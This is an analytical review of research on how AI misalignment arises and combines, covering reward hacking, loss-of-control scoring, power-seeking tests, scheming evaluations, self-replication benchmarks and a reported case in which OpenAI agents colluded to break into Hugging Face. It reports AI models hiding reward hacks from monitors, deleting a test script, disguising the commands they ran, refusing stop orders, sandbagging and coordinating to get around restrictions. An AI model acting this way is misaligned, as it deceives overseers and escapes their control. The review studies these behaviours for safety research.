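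But features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks themselves also increased by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80.

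Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change. On a map, the penalty has a hindering arrow to "mentions the hack" but no arrow to "hacks", because Google could detect no effect there. Monitors find out about hacks from these mentions, so the penalty has the side effect of making hacking harder to catch. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

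The size of the effect may differ in other companies' models. Cheng points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make it easier for Gemini models to learn silent hacking.

Golechha and colleagues at UK AISI found a similar effect from a penalty that had nothing to do with hacking. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, to keep training stable. With this penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but it more often wrote as if it were honestly solving the problem and showed less broad misalignment. The model trained without the penalty was easier to monitor but misbehaved more widely, so a developer who tries to improve either property may make the other worse.

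### Three explanations and their maps

Many of a model's tendencies may depend on a **shared persona**, something like a character within the model. Training the model to write insecure code would make a malicious persona more likely, and that persona would then show up in conversations about politics or philosophy. On the map, the persona is a hidden node with arrows to many tendencies, and there are no arrows between the tendencies themselves. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found direct support for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters, and strengthening or weakening it made a model more or less misaligned.

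If this is right, permission to cheat should block the spread, because cheating with permission is not evidence of bad character. Good tendencies should also spread. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this with GPT-OSS-20B in *Beneficial Trait RL*, but got much weaker results with other models. They attribute the weaker results partly to the quality of their data.

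Bad tendencies may appear together because they have **shared incentives**. A model may have learned to seek reward by satisfying the grader, and lying and cheating are two ways to do that. The map then has arrows from reward-seeking to lying and to cheating, and their strength depends on what the model predicts the grader will reward. Misbehaviour should stop where the model predicts no reward for it. This fits the o3 results, and also the models that cheated on code without misbehaving elsewhere. It does not explain Betley and colleagues' results well, because their model learned by imitation, without a grader, and a grader would be unlikely to reward calls for human enslavement.

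**Damage from fine-tuning.** Any narrow training may weaken the safety training that came before it. If so, the arrow should start from "narrow fine-tuning" rather than from the bad tendency. Two comparisons count against this as the main cause. The copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and Anthropic's inoculated model mostly did too, although it had learned to cheat just as thoroughly. But damage does seem to contribute. In the UK AISI experiments, training on documents about reward hacking raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had seen no such rise in its own model.

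The persona explanation fits best when a model misbehaves on subjects far from its training, and the incentive explanation fits best when the misbehaviour tracks what is rewarded. Each may be true of different models, or of the same model at different stages. To tell them apart, researchers could take a model that has learned to cheat and use Højmark and colleagues' method to convince it that its grader rewards honesty. A model that seeks reward should become honest, at least while it expects a grader to check, whereas a model with a malicious persona should keep lying in at least some cases.

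The answer would affect what developers do about reward hacking that they cannot fully prevent. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes training the model so that any reward hacking strengthens a mild and controllable desire for reward instead of a desire for power. This would work only if developers can use training to control which of the two desires reward hacking strengthens. Inoculation prompting is the best evidence so far that they can.

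## Which combinations of motive and ability lead to loss of control?

A model that is inclined to cheat or deceive can do little damage if it lacks the necessary skills, or if someone notices and stops it. In 2026, Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a score and tested it on 13 models. Their study is the closest so far to a tested map of how motive and ability combine. Models with higher scores behaved worse in simulations, but the simulations were not very independent of the score.

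### Three factors, thirteen aspects

The score borrows from criminology and psychology, where some theories explain harmful acts by a combination of motivation, ability and weak control. Risk reports that Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published in 2026 use the detective's version of the same idea: means, motive and opportunity. Huang and colleagues have three factors, which they divide into 13 aspects and measure with 29 tasks:

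- *Misaligned motive* (10 tasks) covers curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, sycophancy and pro-AI bias, which means favouring AI over people.
- *Harm-enabling capability* (8 tasks) covers autonomy, cyber capability, and abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.
- *Monitoring evasion* (11 tasks) covers situational awareness, deception, persuasion, sabotage of the monitoring, and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

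Some tasks are small experiments. To measure self-preservation, the researchers pick dilemmas that a model answers the same way every time, make that answer threaten the model's survival, and count how often the model switches answers. To measure sandbagging, they ask about dangerous knowledge twice, once in what looks like a monitored evaluation and once in what looks like unmonitored use. Only a drop in accuracy under monitoring counts, so a model that lacks the knowledge gets a low score.

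Other tasks are less convincing. One of the two curiosity tasks measures how often a model asks for clarification of ambiguous questions, so a careful assistant scores higher on misaligned motive.

Monitoring evasion also differs somewhat from the detective's "opportunity", because it is a skill of the model, whereas opportunity depends on the surroundings. The *International AI Safety Report* includes the environment among its conditions for loss of control, but a model's overall score would be the same whether its developer gave it a chat window or the controls of a data centre.

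### Multiplying or adding

Each task gives a result between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning more risk. Huang and colleagues average the tasks within each aspect, then the aspects within each factor, and multiply the three factor scores to get a loss-of-control (LoC) score:

LoC = M × C × E

M is misaligned motive, C is harm-enabling capability and E is monitoring evasion. For a particular scenario, the score for one relevant aspect of each factor replaces that factor's average.

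Suppose one model is very capable and evasive but has almost no misaligned motive (M = 0.05, C = 0.90, E = 0.85), while a mediocre model scores 0.45 on all three factors. Averaging the scores gives 0.60 for the capable model and 0.45 for the mediocre one, so the capable model looks more dangerous. Multiplying them gives about 0.04 and 0.09, which reverses the order. Multiplication works like a graded AND, because a very low score on one factor keeps the product low however high the others are.

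However, the formula averages the scores within each factor. A model with 0.9 for power-seeking and 0.1 for each of the other four motives has an M of 0.26, while a model with 0.3 for all five has an M of 0.30. If one strong motive is enough to cause trouble, the first model is more worrying, and the formula should use the highest motive score instead of the average.

The choice between multiplying and adding matters most when one factor is close to zero, but none of the 13 models had a factor score as low as the 0.05 in the example. Their LoC scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, and no factor can exceed 1. The LoC scores are not probabilities, so 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control.

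### How well the score predicted failures

To test the score, Huang and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in four groups. In "autonomous misevolution", a model expands its own abilities without permission. In "malicious competition", it attacks rival programs. In "covert scheming", it pursues a hidden aim while appearing to comply, and in "cooperative subversion", it works with other AI systems to get around restrictions.

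Every scenario combines one aspect from each factor. In one that combines self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, an agent on a shared computer is running out of memory. It can shut down another program and describe this to the monitor as routine optimisation. Each scenario has 20 versions that differ only in surface details, which makes 400 cases. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 served as both the monitor and the judge of whether the harmful act had taken place. A case counted as a failure only if the tested model carried out the act and the monitor missed it.

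Across the 13 models, the correlation between the LoC score and the average failure rate was 0.84. When the researchers instead compared individual scenarios, with one data point for each model in each scenario, the correlations were lower:

| Scenarios | Data points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misevolution | 65 | 0.51 |
| Malicious competition | 65 | 0.55 |
| Covert scheming | 65 | 0.62 |
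| Cooperative subversion | 65 | 0.64 |
| All four groups | 260 | 0.57 |

Based on the squared correlations, a straight-line relationship accounts for about 71% of the variation in the model averages but only 32% of the variation in individual scenarios. Some of the difference is noise, because a failure rate estimated from 20 cases can easily be off by 10 percentage points. Still, an evaluator should trust the score more for ranking models than for predicting where a particular model will go wrong.

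GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often. Huang and colleagues attribute this to monitoring evasion, the factor on which models differed most. Situational awareness was high in almost all models, averaging 0.71, while sandbagging averaged 0.18 and sabotage 0.21. Most models could tell they were being monitored, but far fewer acted on it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, combined strong awareness with little active evasion. This is more evidence that awareness alone is a poor predictor of misbehaviour, although models from different companies also differ in many unmeasured ways.

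### What happened when the researchers changed a model

Three of Alibaba's Qwen models can answer either directly or after reasoning at length. Turning reasoning on raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%, with the largest effect on pro-AI bias. It also generally improved their capabilities, especially autonomy. Each model serves as its own control, but the motive tasks are all questions and dialogues. Reasoning may therefore have changed how the models answer questions about power or survival more than how they would act.

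The researchers also tried to reduce failures by fine-tuning one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on roughly 1,000 examples of good behaviour for each motive they targeted. The last column gives the model's average score on five tests of general ability.

| Motives targeted | Failure rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32% | 86.2 |
| The highest-scoring one | 28% | 85.2 |
| The three scoring above 0.3 | 25% | 85.7 |
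| All five | 25% | 83.5 |

Training against the three worst motives (self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy) worked as well as training against all five, and reduced general ability less. Because this was an intervention, it supports a causal arrow from these motives to failure in a way that the correlations cannot. But Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison copy of the model on unrelated good behaviour, so the improvement might come from safety training in general.

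They also told the monitor that this model was best at evading it through deception and persuasion. That lowered the original model's failure rate from 32% to 30%. Failures fell by 11 percentage points in malicious competition and by 5 in cooperative subversion, so they must have risen in the other two groups for the overall rate to fall by only 2 points. The rise could be due to chance, or the advice may have distracted the monitor from other kinds of evasion.

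Together, the better monitor and the targeted training cut the failure rate to 22%. If the two effects added up, the rate would have been 23%. If each remedy had cut failures by the same proportion as it did alone, the rate would have been 23.4%. Both predictions are close to the actual result, so the experiment can't show whether motive and evasion combine by adding or multiplying. Distinguishing the two would require much stronger remedies.

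### Reasons for doubt

The correlation of 0.84 is based on only thirteen models, and by a standard calculation its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treats the models as independent and five of them are Qwen models.

Many of the scenarios also push the model towards the harmful act. In one, the instructions tell a security agent to hide a copy of malicious code before destroying the original. In another, they tell an agent that controlling the training process means controlling the creation of superintelligence. A model that fails in such a scenario may just be following a bad instruction, with no misaligned motive of its own. That is still dangerous, but it is closer to misuse than to an AI system escaping control on its own.

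The researchers also built the scenarios from the same 13 aspects as the score. Every scenario includes a motive and a need for evasion, so the test could not reveal a route to harm that lacks one of the three factors. A failure requires the model to both complete the act and escape the monitor, so capability and evasion are partly built into the outcome. The sabotage tasks are especially close to this outcome because they measure how often a model gets a harmful task past a monitor.

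A single trait, general compliance with harmful requests, might explain most of the correlation. Some of the evasion tasks ask a model to disguise a harmful request or to argue another model out of a refusal. A more compliant model would score higher on these tasks and also fail in more scenarios. Compliance would then be a confounder, and the three factors would predict failure without combining to cause it.

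Huang and colleagues could check some of this with data they already have, by comparing the product with a sum, with each pair of factors and with capability alone, but they report none of these comparisons. They argue that capability alone can't explain the results, because the ranking of the strongest models doesn't follow it, and because Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 reach similar LoC scores through quite different mixtures of the factors. They defend the scenarios as extensions of behaviour documented in earlier studies, and point out that nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. But they accept that the field needs more realistic simulations and that their formula doesn't settle the finer interactions between the factors.

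### Power-seeking without instructions

The SysAdmin study (July 2026) comes closer to testing what models do of their own accord. Azarm and colleagues put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ordinary jobs, such as creating a user account that can only read certain files. More power would have helped with these jobs but wasn't necessary. For instance, a model that created the account and also gave itself permanent administrator rights would count as seeking power.

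The researchers independently varied whether the prompt included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether it included a notice that someone would review the model's work for shortcuts. Each model did 10 runs of 10 tasks in each of the four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The table shows how often an AI judge flagged power-seeking.

| | No review notice | Review notice |
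|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 2.00% | 2.14% |
| **Threat** | 1.00% | 2.14% |

The bottom row is no higher than the top row, which is evidence against the idea that fear of termination makes models seek power. The low figure for the threat alone is probably due to chance, since it represents 7 flagged tasks out of 700, compared with 14 in the condition above it.

Human reviewers rejected 11 of the judge's 51 flags, leaving 40 cases, or 1.4% of tasks. After this correction, rates by model ranged from zero for xAI's Grok-4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.6%. Even the corrected figure for Gemini is probably too high, because its behavior looks more like confusion than ambition. It could see a list of upcoming tasks and treated the list as permission to start on them.

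Lack of ability does not explain the low rates, at least for Gemini. When the researchers explicitly told it to acquire privileges and resist termination, the judge found power-seeking in all 40 runs. This fits the multiplicative rule, under which a capable model with very little motive should rarely cause harm.

Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, with a rate of 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer. Difficulty may lead models to take more access, but power-seeking could also make tasks longer, because unnecessary actions use up turns. Only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, showed the pattern clearly when considered individually.

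Reward hacking was more common than power-seeking in some models, and the differences between models suggest a cause missing from the 13 aspects. GPT-5.2 completed up to 75% of its tasks but cheated in about 8%, once by deleting the test script after failing for 15 turns. Grok-4 Fast usually gave up after four or five turns, completed at most 43% of its tasks and almost never cheated. Azarm and colleagues conclude that cheating requires ability, motivation and *persistence*, which they describe as an unwillingness to accept failure. In the LoC score, persistence would appear only indirectly, as part of autonomy, and mostly as a strength.

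Some models also refused orders to stop, for reasons that had little to do with wanting power. In some runs, the researchers sent the model a security alert, with a valid code, ordering it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about two-thirds of the time because it thought an attacker had stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message instead. Such suspicion is useful when attackers may try to manipulate an agent, but here it made the models harder to control.

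The study can't show whether these models seek power as a means or as a goal, because it didn't include a version of the tasks in which extra power is useless. It also covers only one kind of work, in runs of at most 250 turns. Agents that worked for days behaved very differently in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

That month, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, were communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

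The agents had considerable abilities. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret string for any task. They later found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet and ran their own code on the company's servers. They also learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. METR believes that the group reached some milestones that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and handed over their notes before their time ran out. A score that measures one model at a time would leave out much of what they could do together.

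The agents' motive was mostly to get a passing grade. The Decoder initially described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, in line with OpenAI's first account. METR put more weight on a different aim, which was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Another 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, which is power-seeking as a means, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. (An agent could have several motives.)

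This result is awkward for the LoC score because reward hacking isn't one of its five motives. A high self-preservation score would also have been a poor warning. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, though only after others persuaded them, and often because they thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing.

Most agents understood that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical objections. One declined to take part. Another wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined, so differences in motive between individual agents can't have mattered much.

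The test environment gave the agents plenty of opportunity. ExploitGym reports that about 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had no honest way to pass. The agents all used the same internal software repository, where they began leaving each other messages, and some had enough budget to run for days. OpenAI had also turned off its filters against cyber misuse for the test.

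The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a secret string obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the string they had worked out on the first night. On a causal map, this belief belongs between the wish to pass and the attack on Hugging Face. Correcting it would have removed the agents' main reason for the attack, though it would not have made them honest.

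Monitoring evasion fits the incident least well. The agents often tried to get around automatic checks, but METR found only rare and fairly weak attempts to deceive people, such as giving malicious code a harmless description. About 7% of the agents' records contained faked results, and all those METR found were obvious small tests. Even so, the attack continued until Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that existing safeguards failed.

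An agent doesn't need to be good at hiding if nobody checks on it in time. The third factor in the formula should therefore be the chance that oversight fails, which depends on both the quality of the monitoring and the model's skill at evading it. Every scenario Huang and colleagues wrote had a working monitor, so their results could not have revealed this problem.

The break-in was not a loss of control by their strict definition, because Hugging Face could still cut off access. But the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that date, and METR's investigation did not cover it.

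The evidence about motives is also limited. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. They did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and they could not run experiments on the model behind the other 95%. OpenAI describes that model as an internal research prototype it did not intend to release, and calls it the "highly-persistent internal model". The name suggests persistence, the same trait that separated GPT-5.2 from Grok-4 Fast.

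One incident can show that a combination of motive and ability was enough for loss of control, but not which parts were necessary. One way to find out would be to run the same agents again with solvable tasks, or with no way to communicate, and see whether they still looked for a way out. But OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the main model, and even its own researchers can no longer use it.

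## Do tests of component abilities predict dangerous behaviour?

Tests of component abilities can give some assurance that a model cannot yet do something dangerous. They are much worse at predicting how often a capable model will do it. Huang and colleagues' three-factor score predicted failures in simulations, but it measured motives as well as abilities.

### The reasoning behind early-warning tests

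A *precursor* is a simpler ability that a dangerous one seems to require. For example, scheming probably requires a model to reason about itself, so a company that tests self-reasoning might get some warning before a model can scheme. Several AI companies have written precursor tests into their safety policies. These tests give useful warning only if the dangerous ability depends on the precursor, they detect the precursor, and the precursor appears early enough for people to act.

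If a dangerous behaviour B requires an ability A, a model without A can't do B, but having A may not be enough, because B may also need other abilities, a motive or an opportunity. Knowing that B requires A therefore helps an evaluator predict when B will be absent, but not how much of B a model will show.

Suppose models' scores on A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each model's score on B is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 up to its score on A. A is then a perfect precursor, because no model scores higher on B than on A. Even so, the correlation between them is only about 0.65, and A accounts for about 43% of the variation in B. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that A is unnecessary. Better evidence would be a model that clearly has B but lacks A.

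Predicting absence is hard too, because a failed test is only weak evidence that a model lacks A. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a case where better tools and instructions alone raised a model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. If an early-warning threshold had been within that range, the model would have been above or below it depending on which tools and instructions the testers gave it.

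### Apollo Research's check of its own tests

In May 2024, Apollo Research built tests for two precursors of scheming, which it used to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. That December, it published tests of scheming itself, in which a model has a goal and discovers that its developers or users want something else. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of results.

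The first precursor was self-reasoning. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a mild swearword, but a filter scrambles the word. The model must notice that something is changing its output and take the word off the filter's list. The second precursor was theory of mind. In one task, the model orders supplies for the user's gender-reveal party. It has to learn the baby's sex from the doctor's email, then keep it from the user, which includes deleting two emails.

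Every task had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints at each step. Apollo Research ran 22 models 100 times on each test and first checked whether the tests behaved sensibly:

| | Precursor tests | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy version had a higher success rate than medium | 75.9% | 55.3% |
| Medium version had a higher success rate than easy | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Correlation with general capability | 0.816 | 0.412 |

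In the remaining cases, the two versions had equal success rates. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard versions, because many models scored zero on both.

Apollo Research then tried to predict the scheming results in three ways. One was to look for warning thresholds, such as a precursor score below which no model scored more than 0.1 on scheming. It tried 100 pairs of precursor and scheming thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs missed few scheming models, but these were often nearly trivial, such as a pair that warned only of scheming scores above 0.85. Many of the more useful pairs missed models they should have caught.

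Models should also score higher on a precursor than on the ability it precedes. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions of the tests but not the hard ones. A straight-line prediction of scheming scores from precursor scores explained little of the variation. The prediction was more accurate between the easy versions than between the medium or hard ones, but nobody could have known that in advance. Apollo Research concluded that the tests were clearly not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions, although it describes the analysis as less rigorous than a full paper.

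### A wrong map, poor tests or too few models?

The map behind these tests has arrows from self-reasoning and theory of mind to scheming, and treats both abilities as necessary. Some models scored low on tests of these abilities but higher on scheming. This is only weak evidence against the map, because the hard tests of these abilities often depend on a single unusual insight. A model that can reason about itself may still fail the filter task because it does not consider the possibility that something is altering its words.

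Poor tests are a better explanation. As evidence, Apollo Research cites the design of the hard precursor tasks and the scheming tests' mixture of capability and propensity. That mixture would also explain why the scheming tests had a lower correlation with general capability.

The hints make the mixture worse, because those in the precursor tests mostly supply information, while those in the scheming tests also supply a motive. In the easy version of the filter task, the prompt tells the model about the filter and where to find the list of forbidden words. In the easy version of one scheming task, the prompt tells the model to achieve its goal at all costs, to ask whether its developers share that goal, and to consider copying itself elsewhere if they don't. We therefore have no particular reason to expect "medium" in one set to predict "medium" in the other.

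Even the hard version of that scheming task includes an instruction that nothing except the model's goal matters. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, argues that scheming requires the model to act of its own accord. By that standard, the tests partly measured how far models would follow an extreme instruction, and we would not expect self-reasoning to predict that.

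Other results suggest that propensity matters. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4 with the version Anthropic released. The released version schemed significantly less, though the two probably differed much less in ability. No test of ability could predict that difference. More capable models schemed more overall, but the results varied a lot between tasks, so different scheming tasks might have changed how well the precursors predicted scheming.

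The study also covered only 22 models. In a sample that small, a correlation must be at least about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so the 0.412 correlation between scheming and general capability fell just short. Even the perfect precursor in the earlier example could easily appear to explain anywhere from 10% to 70% of the variation. Apollo Research needed more models. More runs per model would not have helped much, because 100 runs already put each success rate within about 10 percentage points of its true value. Some of the 22 models were probably closely related, which would make the effective sample even smaller.

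The study shows that these particular tests were not good enough, but it hardly tests the map. Apollo Research recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. This avoids having to choose precursors, but a direct test can't give early warning of an ability that no model yet has.

### Self-replication in parts

UK AISI's RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations published in 2025, tests abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help. The model would have to obtain its own weights, acquire computing power, copy itself onto that hardware and keep its access to it. The tasks are simplified versions of these steps, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud provider.

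AISI tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the hardware and stay there. AISI judged that these models were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world, and had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

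The test results behind that judgement are more than a year old. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. This overlaps with the later stages of self-replication, although running code on someone's server is much easier than installing a large model there.

An average over components can hide how likely a model is to complete the whole task. Suppose that one model has a 95% chance of completing each of the first two stages and a 25% chance of completing each of the last two, while another has a 60% chance at every stage. Both average 60%. If the stages are independent and the models get one attempt at each, the chances of completing all four are:

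- 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6% for the uneven model
- 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 13% for the even one

Retries could raise these figures a lot. Ten attempts at a stage with a 25% success rate give a 94% chance of at least one success. But a real failed attempt might alert a bank or cloud provider, and AISI points out that a model would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. The chance of detection depends on the surroundings as well as the model, so nobody can calculate it from component scores.

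Combining the parts is also a separate skill. AISI found this when it tested whether models could design plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. Models could retrieve the necessary sequences from online databases but struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they put the sequences in the wrong order. A map with arrows from each component ability straight to the finished design, and no node for assembling the sequences, would have predicted more success than AISI saw.

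A low score on one component can also be falsely reassuring. A model that cannot pass an identity check might steal an account from someone who has already passed it, or persuade a person to open one. A model that starts with nothing must complete all four stages of RepliBench, but there may be several ways to complete each stage, and a test usually covers only one or two.

### How general capability creates false links

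Evaluators can also choose components by how well they predict, rather than by theory. *PACE* (2026) proposes to predict a model's performance as an agent from selected non-agent benchmark questions, which are cheaper to run. The reasoning is that both kinds of test draw on overlapping abilities. Such a method can predict well without identifying any causes, because one ability may affect both scores. That may be enough for a company that wants a forecast, but these predictions alone don't justify adding arrows to a causal map.

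Suppose that general capability, G, has a correlation of 0.9 with score X and 0.8 with score Y, and that X and Y have no other connection. The correlation between X and Y is then the product of the other two:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Many researchers would take a correlation of 0.72 as strong evidence of a link. The standard check is the *partial correlation*, which is what remains between X and Y after subtracting from each whatever G predicts:

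(0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0

The partial correlation is correctly zero, but only because this calculation uses the true value of G. In practice, researchers have to estimate general capability from benchmarks. If their estimate has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, its correlations with X and Y fall to 0.81 and 0.72, and the partial correlation rises to 0.34. This looks like a moderate link between X and Y, although there is none.

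Such errors are probably common. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models and warned that leaderboard scores contain a lot of measurement noise.

Adjusting for general capability can also hide a real link between a component ability and dangerous behaviour. If better planning improves a model's performance on most benchmarks, then an average of those benchmarks partly measures planning. Adjusting for that average would remove some of planning's influence on deception from the estimate.

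The same arithmetic applies to Apollo Research's results. General capability had a correlation of 0.816 with the precursor tests and 0.412 with the scheming tests. If general capability were the only link between the two sets of tests, their correlation would be about 0.34 (0.816 × 0.412), and the precursors would still explain about 11% of the variation in scheming. To show that a precursor test is worth running, evaluators should check that it predicts scheming better than a published general capability score does.

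### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this confounding in the safety benchmarks of the time. They combined ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score that accounted for about 70% of the variation among chat models. They then calculated the correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

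| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

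Ren and colleagues found that around half of the benchmarks they studied largely tracked general capability. Knowledge benchmarks tended to correlate strongly with it, while propensity benchmarks had weak or negative correlations. They warn against relying on this pattern without checking each benchmark, because intuition had been a poor guide to which ones would track capability.

When drawing a causal map, strong negative correlations are as misleading as strong positive ones. More capable models were more sycophantic and also knew more about biological hazards. If general capability were the only connection, sycophancy and hazardous knowledge would still have a correlation of about 0.58 (0.67 × 0.88, with rounding). Concluding that sycophancy teaches a model biology would be an obvious mistake, but the same mistake would be much harder to notice if the two scores were for situational awareness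 and deception.

These correlations describe the models available in 2024. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their most capable models, the correlation for biosecurity would weaken or change sign, even with the same benchmark. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend remeasuring the correlations as training methods change.

Factor analysis is a more ambitious way to deal with overlapping scores. It looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the results of many tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three such factors, which seemed to correspond to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors are often proxies for model size. In Kearns's alternative, size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect benchmark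 scores with some measurement error. This removed a dominant factor that was apparently a proxy for size, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than methods based only on scaling. The factors still have no arrows between them, however, so even a good factor analysis doesn't show whether one capability improves another.

### Learning arrows from a leaderboard

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to find the causal arrows between capabilities. They used a public leaderboard with scores for 4,576 open models on six benchmarks. Many of these models were fine-tuned from the same few base models. The base model is a confounder because a strong one tends to raise all the scores of every version built on it. They therefore analysed the versions of each base model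 separately and treated fine-tuning as an intervention.

They arrived at a map with three nodes. General problem-solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. Finding the direction of these arrows without running an experiment required several assumptions:

- A few hidden capabilities determine the benchmark scores through a linear formula that is the same for every base model.
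- The capabilities affect one another linearly and without loops. The arrows are the same for every base model, although their strengths may differ.
- The remaining influences on each capability, such as the choice of fine-tuning data, are nearly independent of one another and do not follow a bell curve.

The first two assumptions clearly failed for some base models. Of the eight most common base models, only five had similar patterns of scores, and the method worked best after Jin and colleagues dropped one of those. The final map covers two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, and the researchers say their causal conclusions apply only to these four. Choosing the base models that fit best makes the fit look better than it would on a new sample.

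The third assumption is doubtful too, because a developer who trains a model to follow instructions will often train it on mathematics at the same time. Jin and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to check this, in which they fine-tuned four models directly on the instruction-following benchmark. The table compares the results with the leaderboard average for general-purpose "instruct" versions, which other people had trained in various ways. All figures are percentage-point changes from the base model.

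| Base model | Instructions, targeted training | Mathematics, targeted training | Instructions, instruct versions | Mathematics, instruct versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +38 | 0 | +41 | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +17 | +5 | +28 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +19 | +3 | +46 | +26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +47 | −1 | +41 | +4 |

These results only weakly support the arrow from instruction following to mathematics, although Jin and colleagues cite them as evidence for it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the instruct versions gained more than half a point in mathematics for each point in instruction following, but targeted training produced less than a fifth of a point. In Llama-3-8B, a 38-point gain in instruction following left mathematics unchanged. (Gemma isn't one of the map's four base models.) Most of the link on the leaderboard therefore probably comes from other parts of the instruct versions' training, and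 the true effect may be small and limited to the Qwen models.

The nodes also overlap. The researchers calculated the factor they call instruction following from a mix of instruction-following and mathematics scores, and the mathematics factor almost entirely from mathematics scores. Some of the connection between the two factors could come from the mathematics scores they share.

None of the six benchmarks measures deception or situational awareness. To use this method on dangerous properties, researchers would need to score many fine-tuned versions of the same base models for those properties. If they compared unrelated models instead, they would need about 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, and companies have independently trained far fewer frontier models than that. Researchers who suspect a particular arrow can learn more by improving one ability in a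 few copies of a single model, as Jin and colleagues did with instruction following, and then testing those copies for the dangerous behaviour.

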